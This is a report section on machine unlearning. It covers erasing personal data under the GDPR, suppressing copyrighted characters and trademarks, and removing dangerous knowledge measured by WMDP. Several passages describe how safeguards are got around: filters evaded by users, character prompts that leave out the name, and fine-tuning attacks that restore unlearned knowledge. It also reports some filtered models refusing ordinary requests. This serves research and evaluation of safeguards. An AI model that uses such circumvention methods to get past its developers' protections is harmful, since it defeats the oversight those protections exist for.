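Some models can't pass this test. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned to mimic someone's voice and a model designed to use its training data to answer questions about particular people. For other models, regulators have to examine the evidence case by case. The EDPB accepts that parameters don't look like records, but says they can still hold information that someone could extract. That information may be wrong, because the model arrived at it statistically, but a false statement about Hanna's health can still be personal data.

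If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, although it still applies to any personal data that users or developers process with it. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the dataset. In serious cases, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, after considering whether retraining or another remedy would be enough.

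The opinion gives less guidance on how to carry out one person's request inside a model. It mentions unlearning as one of the safeguards a developer can offer to strengthen its case for using the data. For example, people could report something a model has memorised about them, along with the prompt that reveals it, so that the developer can reproduce the leak and try to make the model unlearn it. This is practical for leaks that have already been found, but Hanna can't report one that only a stranger has seen.

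A policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi told Euronews (2024) that regulators could not realistically draw such a fine line between anonymous models and others. She also warned that leaving so much to national authorities would lead to inconsistent enforcement.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted in July 2026, acknowledge that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. Privacy World's legal commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this candour but objects that the EDPB doesn't always adjust its requirements to match. The objection has force, because a right to erasure means little if the only options are to delete a whole model or leave it alone. For the most sensitive data, the EDPB takes its answer from search engines.

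### Hiding information without deleting it

When Google removes a result about someone under European law, it removes it only from searches on that person's name. The page stays online, and other searches can still find it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019) trace this right to "delisting" back to the Costeja judgment and treat it as a combination of the right to object and the right to erasure.

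The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019) concerned a €100,000 fine that France's regulator had imposed on Google for refusing to delist results on every version of its search engine. The court held that Google had to remove the results only from the versions for EU member states. Google also had to discourage people in those states from reaching the links through other versions.

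Bogen and colleagues regard this as the closest legal parallel to output suppression, since the court didn't necessarily require Google to delete the information from its underlying storage. In unlearning terms, the ruling also sets a narrow query scope, covering searches on a person's name by people in the EU. It accepts measures that "seriously discourage" access without making it impossible. A developer that filtered Hanna's name and diagnosis from a chatbot's answers would be doing something similar.

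The parallel has limits. A search engine links to a page that somebody else published, so Hanna can also complain to the publisher, and Google knows which link to remove. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, so the developer has to recognise her diagnosis in wording it has never seen.

On the same day, the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-136/17* (2019) confirmed that the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, apply to search engines. But they apply only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means that the operator checks a result after someone complains about it.

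The EDPB's 2026 draft allows the same reasoning for AI training under four conditions. The work must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. The developer must have collected the sensitive data unintentionally and in small amounts, despite trying to avoid it. It must be difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether such data is present. The developer must also take steps to stop the data from spreading.

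Under those steps, the developer should remove Hanna's forum posts from its dataset if her request plausibly shows that they concern her health. If the model reveals her diagnosis, the developer should block that output immediately and consider unlearning in the longer term. However, this part of the guidance deals with sensitive data, so it wouldn't settle a request about her running photographs. The guidance is also still a draft, and the EDPB accepted comments on it until 30 October 2026.

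The draft largely matches existing practice. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) describes a July 2025 meeting where technical experts agreed that developers were not yet routinely retraining models or editing parameters to unlearn data. Most used filters instead. At least one expert objected that users can get around filters, so what a model stores matters even if the model doesn't normally output it.

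### Group photographs, bystanders and lookalikes

To find Hanna's data, the developer has to make decisions that Article 17 leaves open. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a deletion request should cover only pictures of the person alone, or also family photographs and pictures with the person in the background.

If a photograph shows Hanna with 11 other runners, the developer could delete it, which would also remove the others, or blur her face and keep the rest. Blurring affects the other runners less, but the number on her shirt could still identify her through the published race results, and the GDPR also covers indirect identification. Under Article 15, on access to data, giving one person a copy must not harm other people's rights. Article 17 has no matching sentence about data that several people share. Deleting the whole picture seems reasonable for an image model, because losing one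 photograph among millions will hardly affect it. In a small archive of the club's history, the other runners' interests would carry more weight.

Pictures with Hanna in the background are harder to find. Her name won't be in the caption, so the developer would need to run face recognition on every face in the dataset. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dataset contains a billion faces and the program wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000 to Hanna. It would return about 10,000 pictures of other people along with her 40. A stricter setting would reduce the false matches, but it would also miss blurred and distant pictures of her, which are probably the ones the developer needed it to find.

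Such a search would also analyse the faces of people who made no request. The GDPR doesn't require an organisation to collect extra information just to identify someone, as the EDPB points out in its 2026 draft. If the developer can't tell which data is Hanna's, it may not have to act until she supplies enough information to identify it. A bystander who doesn't know that a photograph exists can't supply that information.

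Lookalikes also complicate suppression. If Hanna has a twin sister, a face filter strict enough to block every picture of Hanna will block her sister too. An image model might draw an unnamed nurse who resembles Hanna by chance. A recogniser that uses only the picture will give this chance resemblance the same score as a deliberate imitation. To tell them apart, the presence criterion has to include the prompt or any photograph the user uploaded.

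### Namesakes and aliases

A filter on the name "Hanna Lind" would be a simple way to protect the nurse, but if a government minister had the same name, it would also hide the minister's record from voters. Something similar happened in late 2024, when users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

A filter could look for the name together with details such as Hanna's town or profession. This would leave answers about the minister alone, but it would miss answers about Hanna that omit those details. It would also miss some variations in spelling and formatting. Gray and Smith note that a developer trying to remove someone's address has to find every way of writing it.

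An alias creates the opposite problem, because Hanna's forum posts don't contain her name. To have them deleted, she would have to tell the developer that she is Wren, revealing the link she wanted to keep secret. The EDPB warns that people may censor themselves if they fear that a model could identify them from posts they meant to be anonymous, especially when the model can also search the web. Stopping a model from linking aliases to names may therefore be more useful than deleting the posts of the few people willing to identify themselves.

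### A diagnosis that comes from other people's data

Even if the developer finds and deletes everything about Hanna, a model may still infer from other people's records that she has MS. Suppose the training data describes 1,000 people of Hanna's age who take the same medicines, and 700 of them, including Hanna, have MS. This suggests a 70% chance that someone like her has the disease. After the developer deletes her record, 699 of the remaining 999 have it, so the chance is still about 70%. To change the guess, the developer would have to delete many other people's data. Those people may have agreed to its use, and the same pattern could help a doctor diagnose the disease.

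Bogen and colleagues distinguish a guess a system has stored from one it could make. If a company has saved "probably has MS" in Hanna's customer profile, it can delete that entry. California's regulators treat inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone. If the model can only make the guess after a user supplies the details, there is no entry to delete, so suppressing the answer is more appropriate.

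The EDPB's test for anonymous models does not cover this kind of harm well, because it concerns what someone can learn about the people in the training data. A model could pass that test and still make an accurate guess about someone who was never in the data. The GDPR could still apply to a company that entered Hanna's details into the model, but the developer's training would not be the problem.

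A general rule would suit this target better than a list of names. If a model refuses to guess the health of any identifiable private person, it protects Hanna without the developer knowing who she is. The refusal also reveals nothing about her, whereas a refusal triggered only by her name would suggest there was something to hide. However, the model might also refuse a doctor who has a good reason to ask about a patient.

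### Private people and public figures

The minister who shares Hanna's name has a much weaker claim to be removed from a model. Biographers, journalists and satirists need to be able to discuss her decisions, and Article 17's exception for freedom of expression and information exists partly for such cases. The CJEU also requires delisting decisions to balance the person's rights against those of internet users who may want the information.

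This doesn't make every fact about a public figure a public matter. The minister's voting record should stay, but her home address and her children's school have little to do with her office. Her health might matter if it prevents her from doing her job. Private people can become newsworthy too. If Hanna gave evidence at a hospital inquiry, there would be a good case for keeping her testimony but not her diagnosis. So a developer has to consider each fact as well as the person it concerns.

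Research on unlearning people concentrates on public figures, who have the weakest claim to be forgotten entirely. RWKU's targets are famous people, and the Stephen King example shows how much public culture can disappear with one name. Image models also have more to unlearn about celebrities. Hanna has only 40 photographs online, far below the imitation thresholds that Verma and colleagues estimated for Stable Diffusion, so typing her name into those models probably wouldn't produce her likeness. She is at more risk from someone who uploads her photograph or trains a model on it, and erasing her name would not prevent either.

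### Laws on likeness and intimate images

Recent laws on AI-generated likenesses mostly regulate what people do with a picture, not what a model contains. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If someone published a fake nude of Hanna, she could have it taken down, but the same model could generate a different one, which a search for identical copies would miss.

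Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 intervenes earlier, by making it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In the EU, the EDPB's 2026 draft says scraping must have a lawful purpose, and refers to a joint statement from February 2026 on intimate images, defamatory depictions and other harmful content about real people.

Proposed laws on the use of people's likeness in general have to allow legitimate depictions. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would give people a right to control realistic digital copies of their face and voice, with exceptions for news, documentaries, biographical works, satire and parody. Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, also with an exception for satire and parody.

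In practice, developers do not need such exceptions for intimate images, because hardly any biography or news report depends on a fake nude. They can therefore suppress sexual images of real people in general, without listing names or deciding who is a public figure. A non-sexual picture of the minister, however, could be satire or a fraudulent advertisement, and the image alone may not show which.

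### What developers allow

OpenAI has changed its default for pictures of public figures from one product to another. Its DALL·E image generators were meant to block all such pictures. With the image generator it released in March 2025, OpenAI allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, but tried to block realistic pictures of public figures who were children. OpenAI said the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

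When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it returned to a stricter default. The system was meant to block public figures unless they had agreed to the use of their likeness through a feature called "cameo". A realistic video with a voice is easier to mistake for evidence than a still picture is, which may justify the difference. The choice of default matters because many people will never learn that they can opt out. An opt-out also leaves satirists dependent on the permission of the people they mock, since a politician can use it as easily as a victim of harassment. (Control over the likenesses of the dead is a separate dispute.)

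### Keeping data in order to block it

An opt-out works only if the developer can recognise the person who made it, just as a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him. To keep Hanna Lind's diagnosis out of every answer, a filter might need a record that she is a nurse in a certain town and has MS. If that record leaked, it would do more harm than a model that occasionally guessed her diagnosis correctly.

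If the developer deletes everything about her, its software will find the running club's photographs again the next time it scrapes the web, with no record that she objected. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list that people can join before any scraping, by giving information that identifies them on particular websites. The developer then holds a list of people who care about their privacy, possibly including their aliases.

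How much the developer has to keep depends on the target. To avoid collecting photographs from the running club's website, it needs only the page addresses. To block Hanna's name, it could store a hash, which is a code calculated from the name. The filter can then compare this hash with the hash of each name in an answer. A hash is less revealing than a readable list, but it misses different spellings, and an attacker can test it against a list of common names. Blocking her face requires reference photographs or a numerical description of her features, which someone could also use to pick her out of a crowd.

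The GDPR offers a partial precedent for keeping data under such limits. Under Article 18, someone whose data an organisation has used unlawfully can ask it to restrict the data instead of erasing it. The organisation may then store the data but needs the person's consent for most other uses. A developer could treat a blocking record the same way, by keeping it separate from training data, using it only for the filter and deleting it if Hanna changes her mind. She should also be able to refuse this. Someone hiding from a violent former partner might reasonably accept a small risk that the model will draw her face rather than let a company keep a record of it.

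## How can characters and brands be marked out?

A developer who wants to block Hanna Lind's face can compare each output with photographs of her, but there is no original Spider-Man to compare with. Artists have drawn him since 1962 in many proportions and several costumes, and he also appears as toys, balloons, cakes and people in suits. Bogen and colleagues use him to show how a developer who retrains a model without a character can remove too much or too little.

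Suppose the developer deletes every copyrighted Spider-Man image it can identify, such as comic pages, film stills and posters. The remaining data includes children in Halloween costumes, toys on bedroom shelves and drawings by fans. The retrained model can learn the mask and the web pattern from these, much as CommonCanvas learned Mickey Mouse from holiday snapshots. If the developer instead deletes everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, the new model will not draw Spider-Man, but it will also be unable to draw a garden spider, the French flag or a person.

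A sensible forget set lies in between, but nothing in the data shows exactly where. A mother's photograph of her son in a Spider-Man costume belongs to her, but it also shows a product that Marvel probably licensed, and training on it helps the model learn what the character looks like. Whether to delete it depends on the purpose of the request. When a studio makes the request, copyright law is the obvious place to look for a boundary.

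### What copyright protects in a character

As with artistic styles, United States copyright does not protect ideas, so anyone may draw a hero who climbs walls, but the particular mask with large white eyes and web lines is protected expression. Courts also protect some characters independently of any one picture. In a 2015 case about the Batmobile, a federal appeals court required a character to have visual as well as conceptual qualities, to be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and to be especially distinctive. The Batmobile met this test even though its design had changed between productions. A character can therefore stay protected through changes that would prevent a search for matching images from finding it.

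To infringe, a picture must be "substantially similar" to the protected expression. Bogen and colleagues point out that the common tests are subjective and that no measure of similarity lets a program apply them across all works. Copying a colour scheme, for example, might matter for one work but not for another. A method that suppresses pictures similar to one drawing of Mickey Mouse may also miss those similar to a different drawing of him.

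Two decisions about Superman show why a list of features can't replace the judgement. In 1940, a federal appeals court in New York held that a rival publisher's Wonder Man infringed Superman's copyright, although his skin-tight costume was red and Superman's was blue. In 1983, the same court cleared *The Greatest American Hero*, a television series about a man who flew, survived bullets and wore a red suit with a cape. The court considered the character as a whole, including his clumsiness and his poor use of his powers. A classifier can detect a cape in a still picture, but one picture doesn't show how a character behaves throughout a series.

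Even a substantially similar picture may be lawful as fair use. Courts decide case by case, considering factors such as the new work's purpose and its effect on the market for the original. They are more willing to excuse a close copy that parodies or comments on the original, but a parody can still copy too much. In 1978, a group of underground cartoonists lost a case over comics that showed Mickey Mouse as a promiscuous drug user, because they had copied his appearance more closely than the parody required.

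An image model can't apply these rules because it makes the picture before anyone uses it. The same picture of an overweight Spider-Man asleep on a sofa could illustrate an essay on superhero films or decorate an unlicensed T-shirt. Bogen and colleagues observe that no unlearning method can tell fair uses from others, and that even courts struggle to. They also think someone who generates Mickey Mouse and keeps the picture private is unlikely to face liability. A developer who suppresses a character completely will therefore also block many lawful pictures.

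### Characters that enter the public domain in stages

Copyright also expires one work at a time. In the United States, it lasts 95 years from publication for most older studio works. *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that introduced Mickey Mouse, lost its protection on 1 January 2024. Its Mickey is black and white and has no gloves. The 1929 cartoon in which he first wears white gloves lost its protection a year later. Features that later works introduced stay protected until the copyrights on those works expire.

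On the same schedule, the first Spider-Man story will enter the public domain in 2058. His black costume, introduced in 1984, should follow in 2080, and Miles Morales, introduced as Spider-Man in 2011, in 2107. Other countries calculate the term differently, so a version that is in the public domain in one country may still be protected in another.

A request to erase "Mickey Mouse" therefore includes material that anyone in the United States may use. Erasing the modern Mickey while keeping the 1928 one would probably be harder than erasing cats while keeping tigers, because the two Mickeys share a name as well as a shape. The boundary also moves every January, when more works enter the public domain. A developer can update a filter to match, but a model that has unlearned the character would need more training to produce him again.

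### Generating a character without the name

Many erasure methods identify a character by name. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how well names mark out the characters a model can draw. They tested 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, on five image generators and one video generator.

They first had to decide when to count a character as present. A universal definition of infringement was not feasible, so their test was whether a viewer would recognise the picture as the existing character. For most of the images, they used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret pictures, to make this judgement, with 82.5% accuracy.

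Most of the experiments used the generator Playground v2.5. It produced about 60% of the characters when prompted with their names, and about 48% when prompted with descriptions of around 60 words that left out the names. The researchers then looked for the words that most often accompany each name in image captions from LAION. Five of these words worked almost as well as a full description, and 20 worked better. The two words "videogame" and "plumber" were enough to produce Mario.

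DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman but drew some characters from descriptions. A list of forbidden names would miss both descriptions and misspelled names. Misspelled names usually failed to produce the character, however, so the wording closest to the name was not always the most likely to evoke the character.

A model given the prompt "videogame plumber" draws Mario, probably because most of the video game plumbers in its training data are Mario, but the user may not want him. Blocking those words would be wrong because the request is ordinary and the user should get a different plumber. The query scope therefore has to include such prompts, while the preservation scope has to include the general idea of a video game plumber.

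He and colleagues tested two ways to do this without changing the model. A language model can rewrite the prompt to describe a more generic figure, and the developer can add a "negative prompt", a list of words that the generator steers away from. The table gives the average number of characters that GPT-4V recognised, out of 50.

| Negative prompt | Name as prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
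| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Using the words "copyrighted character" did not help. An image model gets little information about what to avoid from a legal category, and more from the character's name and typical features. Rewriting prompts sometimes failed because it kept those features. The rewritten prompt for Mario still included a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

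The combined method did not make the pictures less relevant. When He and colleagues scored whether each picture still showed the general kind of thing the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.81. On three other image generators, the same method left between two and five recognisable characters out of 50, but on the video generator it left 11.

These results come from older models and very famous characters, so the percentages may differ for current generators or minor characters. The method also depends on the system being able to work out which character a prompt is likely to evoke.

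### How trademarks differ

Spider-Man is also a brand, so pictures of him can raise trademark claims as well as copyright ones. Copyright depends on what a picture copies, while a trademark claim usually depends on whether buyers might be confused into believing that the trademark owner made or approved the product. In the United States, owners of famous marks can also sue for dilution, which covers uses that weaken a mark's distinctiveness or harm its reputation, even if they confuse no one.

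The two tests can give opposite results. In 2025, a federal court in Arizona considered a squeaky dog toy that looked like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey and joked about dog mess. The court found that the toy was unlikely to confuse buyers but did harm the brand's reputation.

Neither test can be applied to a picture alone. A coffee chain's logo in a street scene will rarely mislead anybody, but the same logo on a cup for sale might. A lawyer quoted by IT Brief UK says the risk lies in outputs that reproduce a trademark "in a way that could confuse people". A logo detector can establish that the mark is there, but not whether it could confuse people.

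What a developer can mark out depends on the kind of trademark:

- A logo has a fixed design, so a detector can find it fairly reliably. Removing it everywhere would still leave a model unable to draw a realistic shopping street.
- A shape can identify a brand, but the law doesn't let a company use a trademark to monopolise a functional design. In the European Union, Lego failed to keep a trademark on its basic brick, whose studs hold the bricks together, but kept one on its toy figure. A developer that removed both would be giving Lego more than the trademark does.
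- A word may have an ordinary meaning as well as a commercial one. "Apple" is a trademark for computers, but a prompt for an apple on a desk should produce fruit. "Escalator" began as a brand and became the general name for moving stairs, so it no longer identifies one manufacturer.

Trademarks can last as long as the owner keeps using and renewing them. Disney can therefore hold trademarks in Mickey Mouse after the copyright in his early cartoons has ended. Someone may publish a new comic about the 1928 Mickey, but not in packaging that suggests Disney made it. An image model could draw the same mouse for the permitted comic and for the misleading packaging.

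### Getty's photographs and watermarks

In a British case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, brought copyright and trademark claims against Stability AI over the image model Stable Diffusion. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty withdrew its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was that the finished model, which people in the UK could download, was an "infringing copy." UK law restricts importing and dealing in such copies.

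The High Court rejected this on 4 November 2025. It accepted that something intangible, such as a downloadable model, can be an "article" under the law. But Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that an infringing copy must reproduce the work. The court found that Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, so exposure to them during training did not make the model an infringing copy.

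If that reasoning stands, a rights holder in Getty's position has little basis in UK copyright law for demanding the removal of its works from a model's parameters, although it can still object to particular outputs. The finding may not extend to works that a model has memorised. A week later, a Munich court reached the opposite result, holding that OpenAI's language models themselves contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce.

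Getty did slightly better with its trademark claims. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with imitation watermarks. The law firm CMS reports that the court found infringement in isolated cases involving the iStock watermark and, for version 2.1, the Getty Images watermark. The court rejected the claim based on the marks' reputation, which resembles a dilution claim. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* explains that the court held Stability responsible for the infringing watermarks, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data.

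A watermark is an unusually easy target to specify. Its design hardly varies, few users want it, and removing it does little damage to anything else. But the query scope has to cover every prompt, because a watermark can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention the company. The video generator of He and colleagues also added watermarks to pictures of characters.

The judge allowed Getty to appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Tobitt quotes her view that the meaning of "infringing copy" has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal hearing was due in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal can't settle whether unlicensed training infringes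 UK copyright. The High Court never decided that question, as the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) notes.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

The leading American dispute is about characters. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, Warner Bros. followed in September, and the court has combined the cases. The journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Midjourney* that Disney and Universal object to pictures of characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and that Midjourney defends its training as fair use.

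The studios' lawyer has said the studios want to stop Midjourney copying their films and television programmes, not to close it. This could be a request for removal, suppression or both.

A court order of 29 September 2026 may show how large a task removal would be. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all the image and video data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. The copy must include captions and any retained embeddings, which are numerical summaries that make similar pictures easier to find. The studios should then be able to search for Darth Vader by appearance as well as by name, though they will still have to decide whether to count borderline images, such as a child in a plastic Vader helmet.

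With such data, either side might also try to use a retrained model as evidence. Midjourney could argue that a studio's works did not cause the output because a model trained without them would still draw the character, but Bogen and colleagues reject this kind of argument because the remaining data may contain undetected copies or derivative works. A studio would also have trouble arguing the reverse. Training is partly random, so a difference between the original and retrained models doesn't prove that the studio's works caused it.

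The court had not ruled on the main fair use question by October 2026. In July, Midjourney asked the court to reject the claim that the company contributes to its users' infringement, citing a March Supreme Court decision that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. PayAuthors listed the motion as pending in mid-October.

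The sides also disagree about the studios' own use of AI. In June, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some records. Moon (2026), in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*, reports that Midjourney then asked for more. Midjourney hopes to show that the studios also train models on unlicensed work, which it considers relevant to fair use. This evidence could affect whether Midjourney has to act, but it would not help anyone decide which pictures show Darth Vader.

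### What a usable specification would list

A developer can't copy its specification from a statute, because the law leaves too much to judgement and the model has too little context. The developer can instead write a policy that people can test and dispute. For Spider-Man, that policy would need entries such as these.

| Entry | Example for Spider-Man |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent recognisable pictures, delete Marvel's images from the training data, or both |
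| Versions | The red and blue suit, the black suit and Miles Morales, with expiry dates for each country |
| Identifying features | White-eyed mask, web lines and spider emblem, with a rule for combining them |
| Query scope | Names, translations, descriptions, uploaded pictures and prompts that mention no hero |
| Unclear cases | Costumes, toys, fan art and parody, each marked as allowed or not |
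| Preservation scope | Spiders, acrobats, comic-book layouts, Superman and original masked heroes |
| Anchor concept | A masked hero with a different design |
| Presence criterion | The share of viewers who name Spider-Man without seeing the prompt |

Which images are marked depends heavily on how many features the rule requires. If any one were enough, the model would lose every spider emblem. If the rule required the mask, the emblem and the web lines together, it would miss a picture of Spider-Man from behind, where the mask is hidden. Requiring two of the three would catch that picture if the emblem on his back is visible, but it would also catch an original hero with web lines, a spider emblem and a bare face. Asking viewers to name the character would help with that hero, but it can't replace the entry for unclear cases. For example, viewers will recognise Spider-Man in a photograph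 of a child at a Halloween party, which the developer may want to keep.

For a brand, the developer would also list the exact marks, the goods they cover and the settings in which they may appear. A policy for Apple could forbid the company's logo on an invented phone, allow it in a picture of a city street, and still let the word "apple" produce images of fruit.

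## Should a concept be removed completely, in part or not at all?

The Spider-Man policy defines which pictures show Spider-Man, but not how much the model should unlearn about him. A developer might want a model with no knowledge of him, or one that can discuss the films but won't draw the costume. The choice matters more for dangerous knowledge and nudity, where removing everything and allowing everything can both do serious harm. The table lists five options for these two targets, from strongest to weakest.

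| Option | Dangerous virology in a language model | Nudity in an image model |
|---|---|---|
| Lose the concept altogether | The model knows nothing about the subject | The model can neither draw an unclothed body nor recognise one |
| Stop producing it, but still recognise it | It can explain why a request is dangerous but can't fulfil it | It can label a nude painting but can't make one |
| Break one association | It knows a virus and a laboratory method, but not how to apply one to the other | It can draw nude figures, but not with a real person's face |
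| Restrict it by user or context | Approved virologists get full answers | A medical publisher gets anatomical pictures |
| Keep it | Everyone gets full answers | Everyone gets whatever they ask for |

Recognizing a concept and producing it are easiest to separate in an image system, where a developer can remove nudity from the generator and keep a separate classifier that detects it. A language model uses the same parameters to discuss a subject and to give instructions, and the two differ in how much detail they contain. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget bomb-making has to lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too.

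Breaking one association removes the least knowledge, but the model may reconstruct the link from the knowledge that remains. Restricting access keeps all of the model's knowledge available to approved users, but it works only while the developer controls the computers that run the model.

### What WMDP measures

Researchers usually test the removal of dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. As described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), it has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Later work, such as *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), uses a version with 3,668 questions.

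The questions cover knowledge that comes earlier in the process of building a weapon, lies close to the dangerous part or forms one component of it. They don't ask directly how to build one, since publishing such questions could help attackers. To check whether these questions were a fair substitute, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

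A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Some of the score also comes from guesswork. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

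Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, which pushes a model's internal activity on dangerous texts towards that of a novice. It reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The retain set consisted of general Wikipedia articles, so it didn't distinguish dangerous virology from harmless virology. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this kind of damage to the vocabulary and reasoning that dangerous and harmless science share.

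Li and colleagues had already chosen partial removal in two ways. They measured chemical knowledge but didn't try to remove it, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They also wrote mainly about offensive techniques, so that unlearning would spare defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures.

Li and colleagues' decision to include viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, is easier to dispute. Almost a quarter of the original biology questions concern them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that gene therapy depends on these vectors, but think wide public access to information about them is unlikely to be of much value. That information might be valuable to a patient deciding whether to join a gene therapy trial.

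### Dangerous recipes and school chemistry

Bogen and colleagues give two examples of dangerous data that a developer can easily identify and delete from a dataset: the molecular structure of the smallpox virus and intimate pictures published without consent. Most dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from harmless knowledge. They point out that a school chemistry course contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, although no single lesson is dangerous. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the whole course, and the model could then no longer explain how a battery works or why some cleaning products are unsafe to mix.

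Bogen and colleagues also acknowledge that having a formula is far from having a weapon. How much a model helps depends on what the user already knows. Someone who has found a recipe elsewhere may need only one harmless-looking detail about a chemical reaction, and no list of forbidden topics would include it.

This is a strong argument against expecting complete removal, but it doesn't show that partial removal is useless. Someone who has to derive each step from first principles needs more skill and time than someone who can ask the model for instructions. Even a user who gets around a model's refusals can't extract knowledge it doesn't have. The value of partial removal therefore depends on how much effort it adds, which experiments can measure.

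### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

The best evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with most of the dangerous text removed. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, which was about 8% of the main training data. When they scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered model did no better than chance on the biology questions. They measured no loss in its general abilities.

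They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the model on about 300 million tokens of text on these topics. The filtered model resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods that are applied after training. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia articles undid those protections, but it gave the filtered model no dangerous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered either single tokens or whole documents from the training data. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

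Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much error on test answers rose compared with an unfiltered model, so a good method has a high figure for medicine and a low one for biology. The last column shows how much medical text an attacker needed to retrain the model to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

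| Method | Medicine | Biology | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

With suppression during training, the attack took about 20 times as long as with document filtering alone, and the model lost a modest amount of biology performance. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, because two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training text, or perhaps a few hundred research articles.

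Medical articles, however, are easier to find than instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps of further training can probably run thousands, so computing power is a weak barrier. They expect suitable data to be harder to obtain, possibly costing tens of thousands of dollars and requiring expert help. That would stop many individuals but not a government laboratory. Nobody has measured how the effort of collecting dangerous data compares with that of collecting these substitutes.

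### Knowing enough to refuse

A model that has lost a subject may still be able to tell when a question is about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as their unfiltered model. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

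Rathi and Radford suggest that, to refuse a question, the model only has to detect that the subject is unfamiliar. This would explain why the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Detecting unfamiliar subjects is enough to refuse a whole field, but not to answer a nurse's question about protective clothing while declining one about making a virus more infectious.

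*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues for keeping the dangerous text in the training data. Its method puts a special marker before dangerous sentences during training, and the model learns the dangerous answers only under that marker, alongside a refusal. The refusals spread to related harmless questions much less than with ordinary refusal training. But the knowledge remains in the model, so the method seems a poor choice if the developer plans to publish the parameters.

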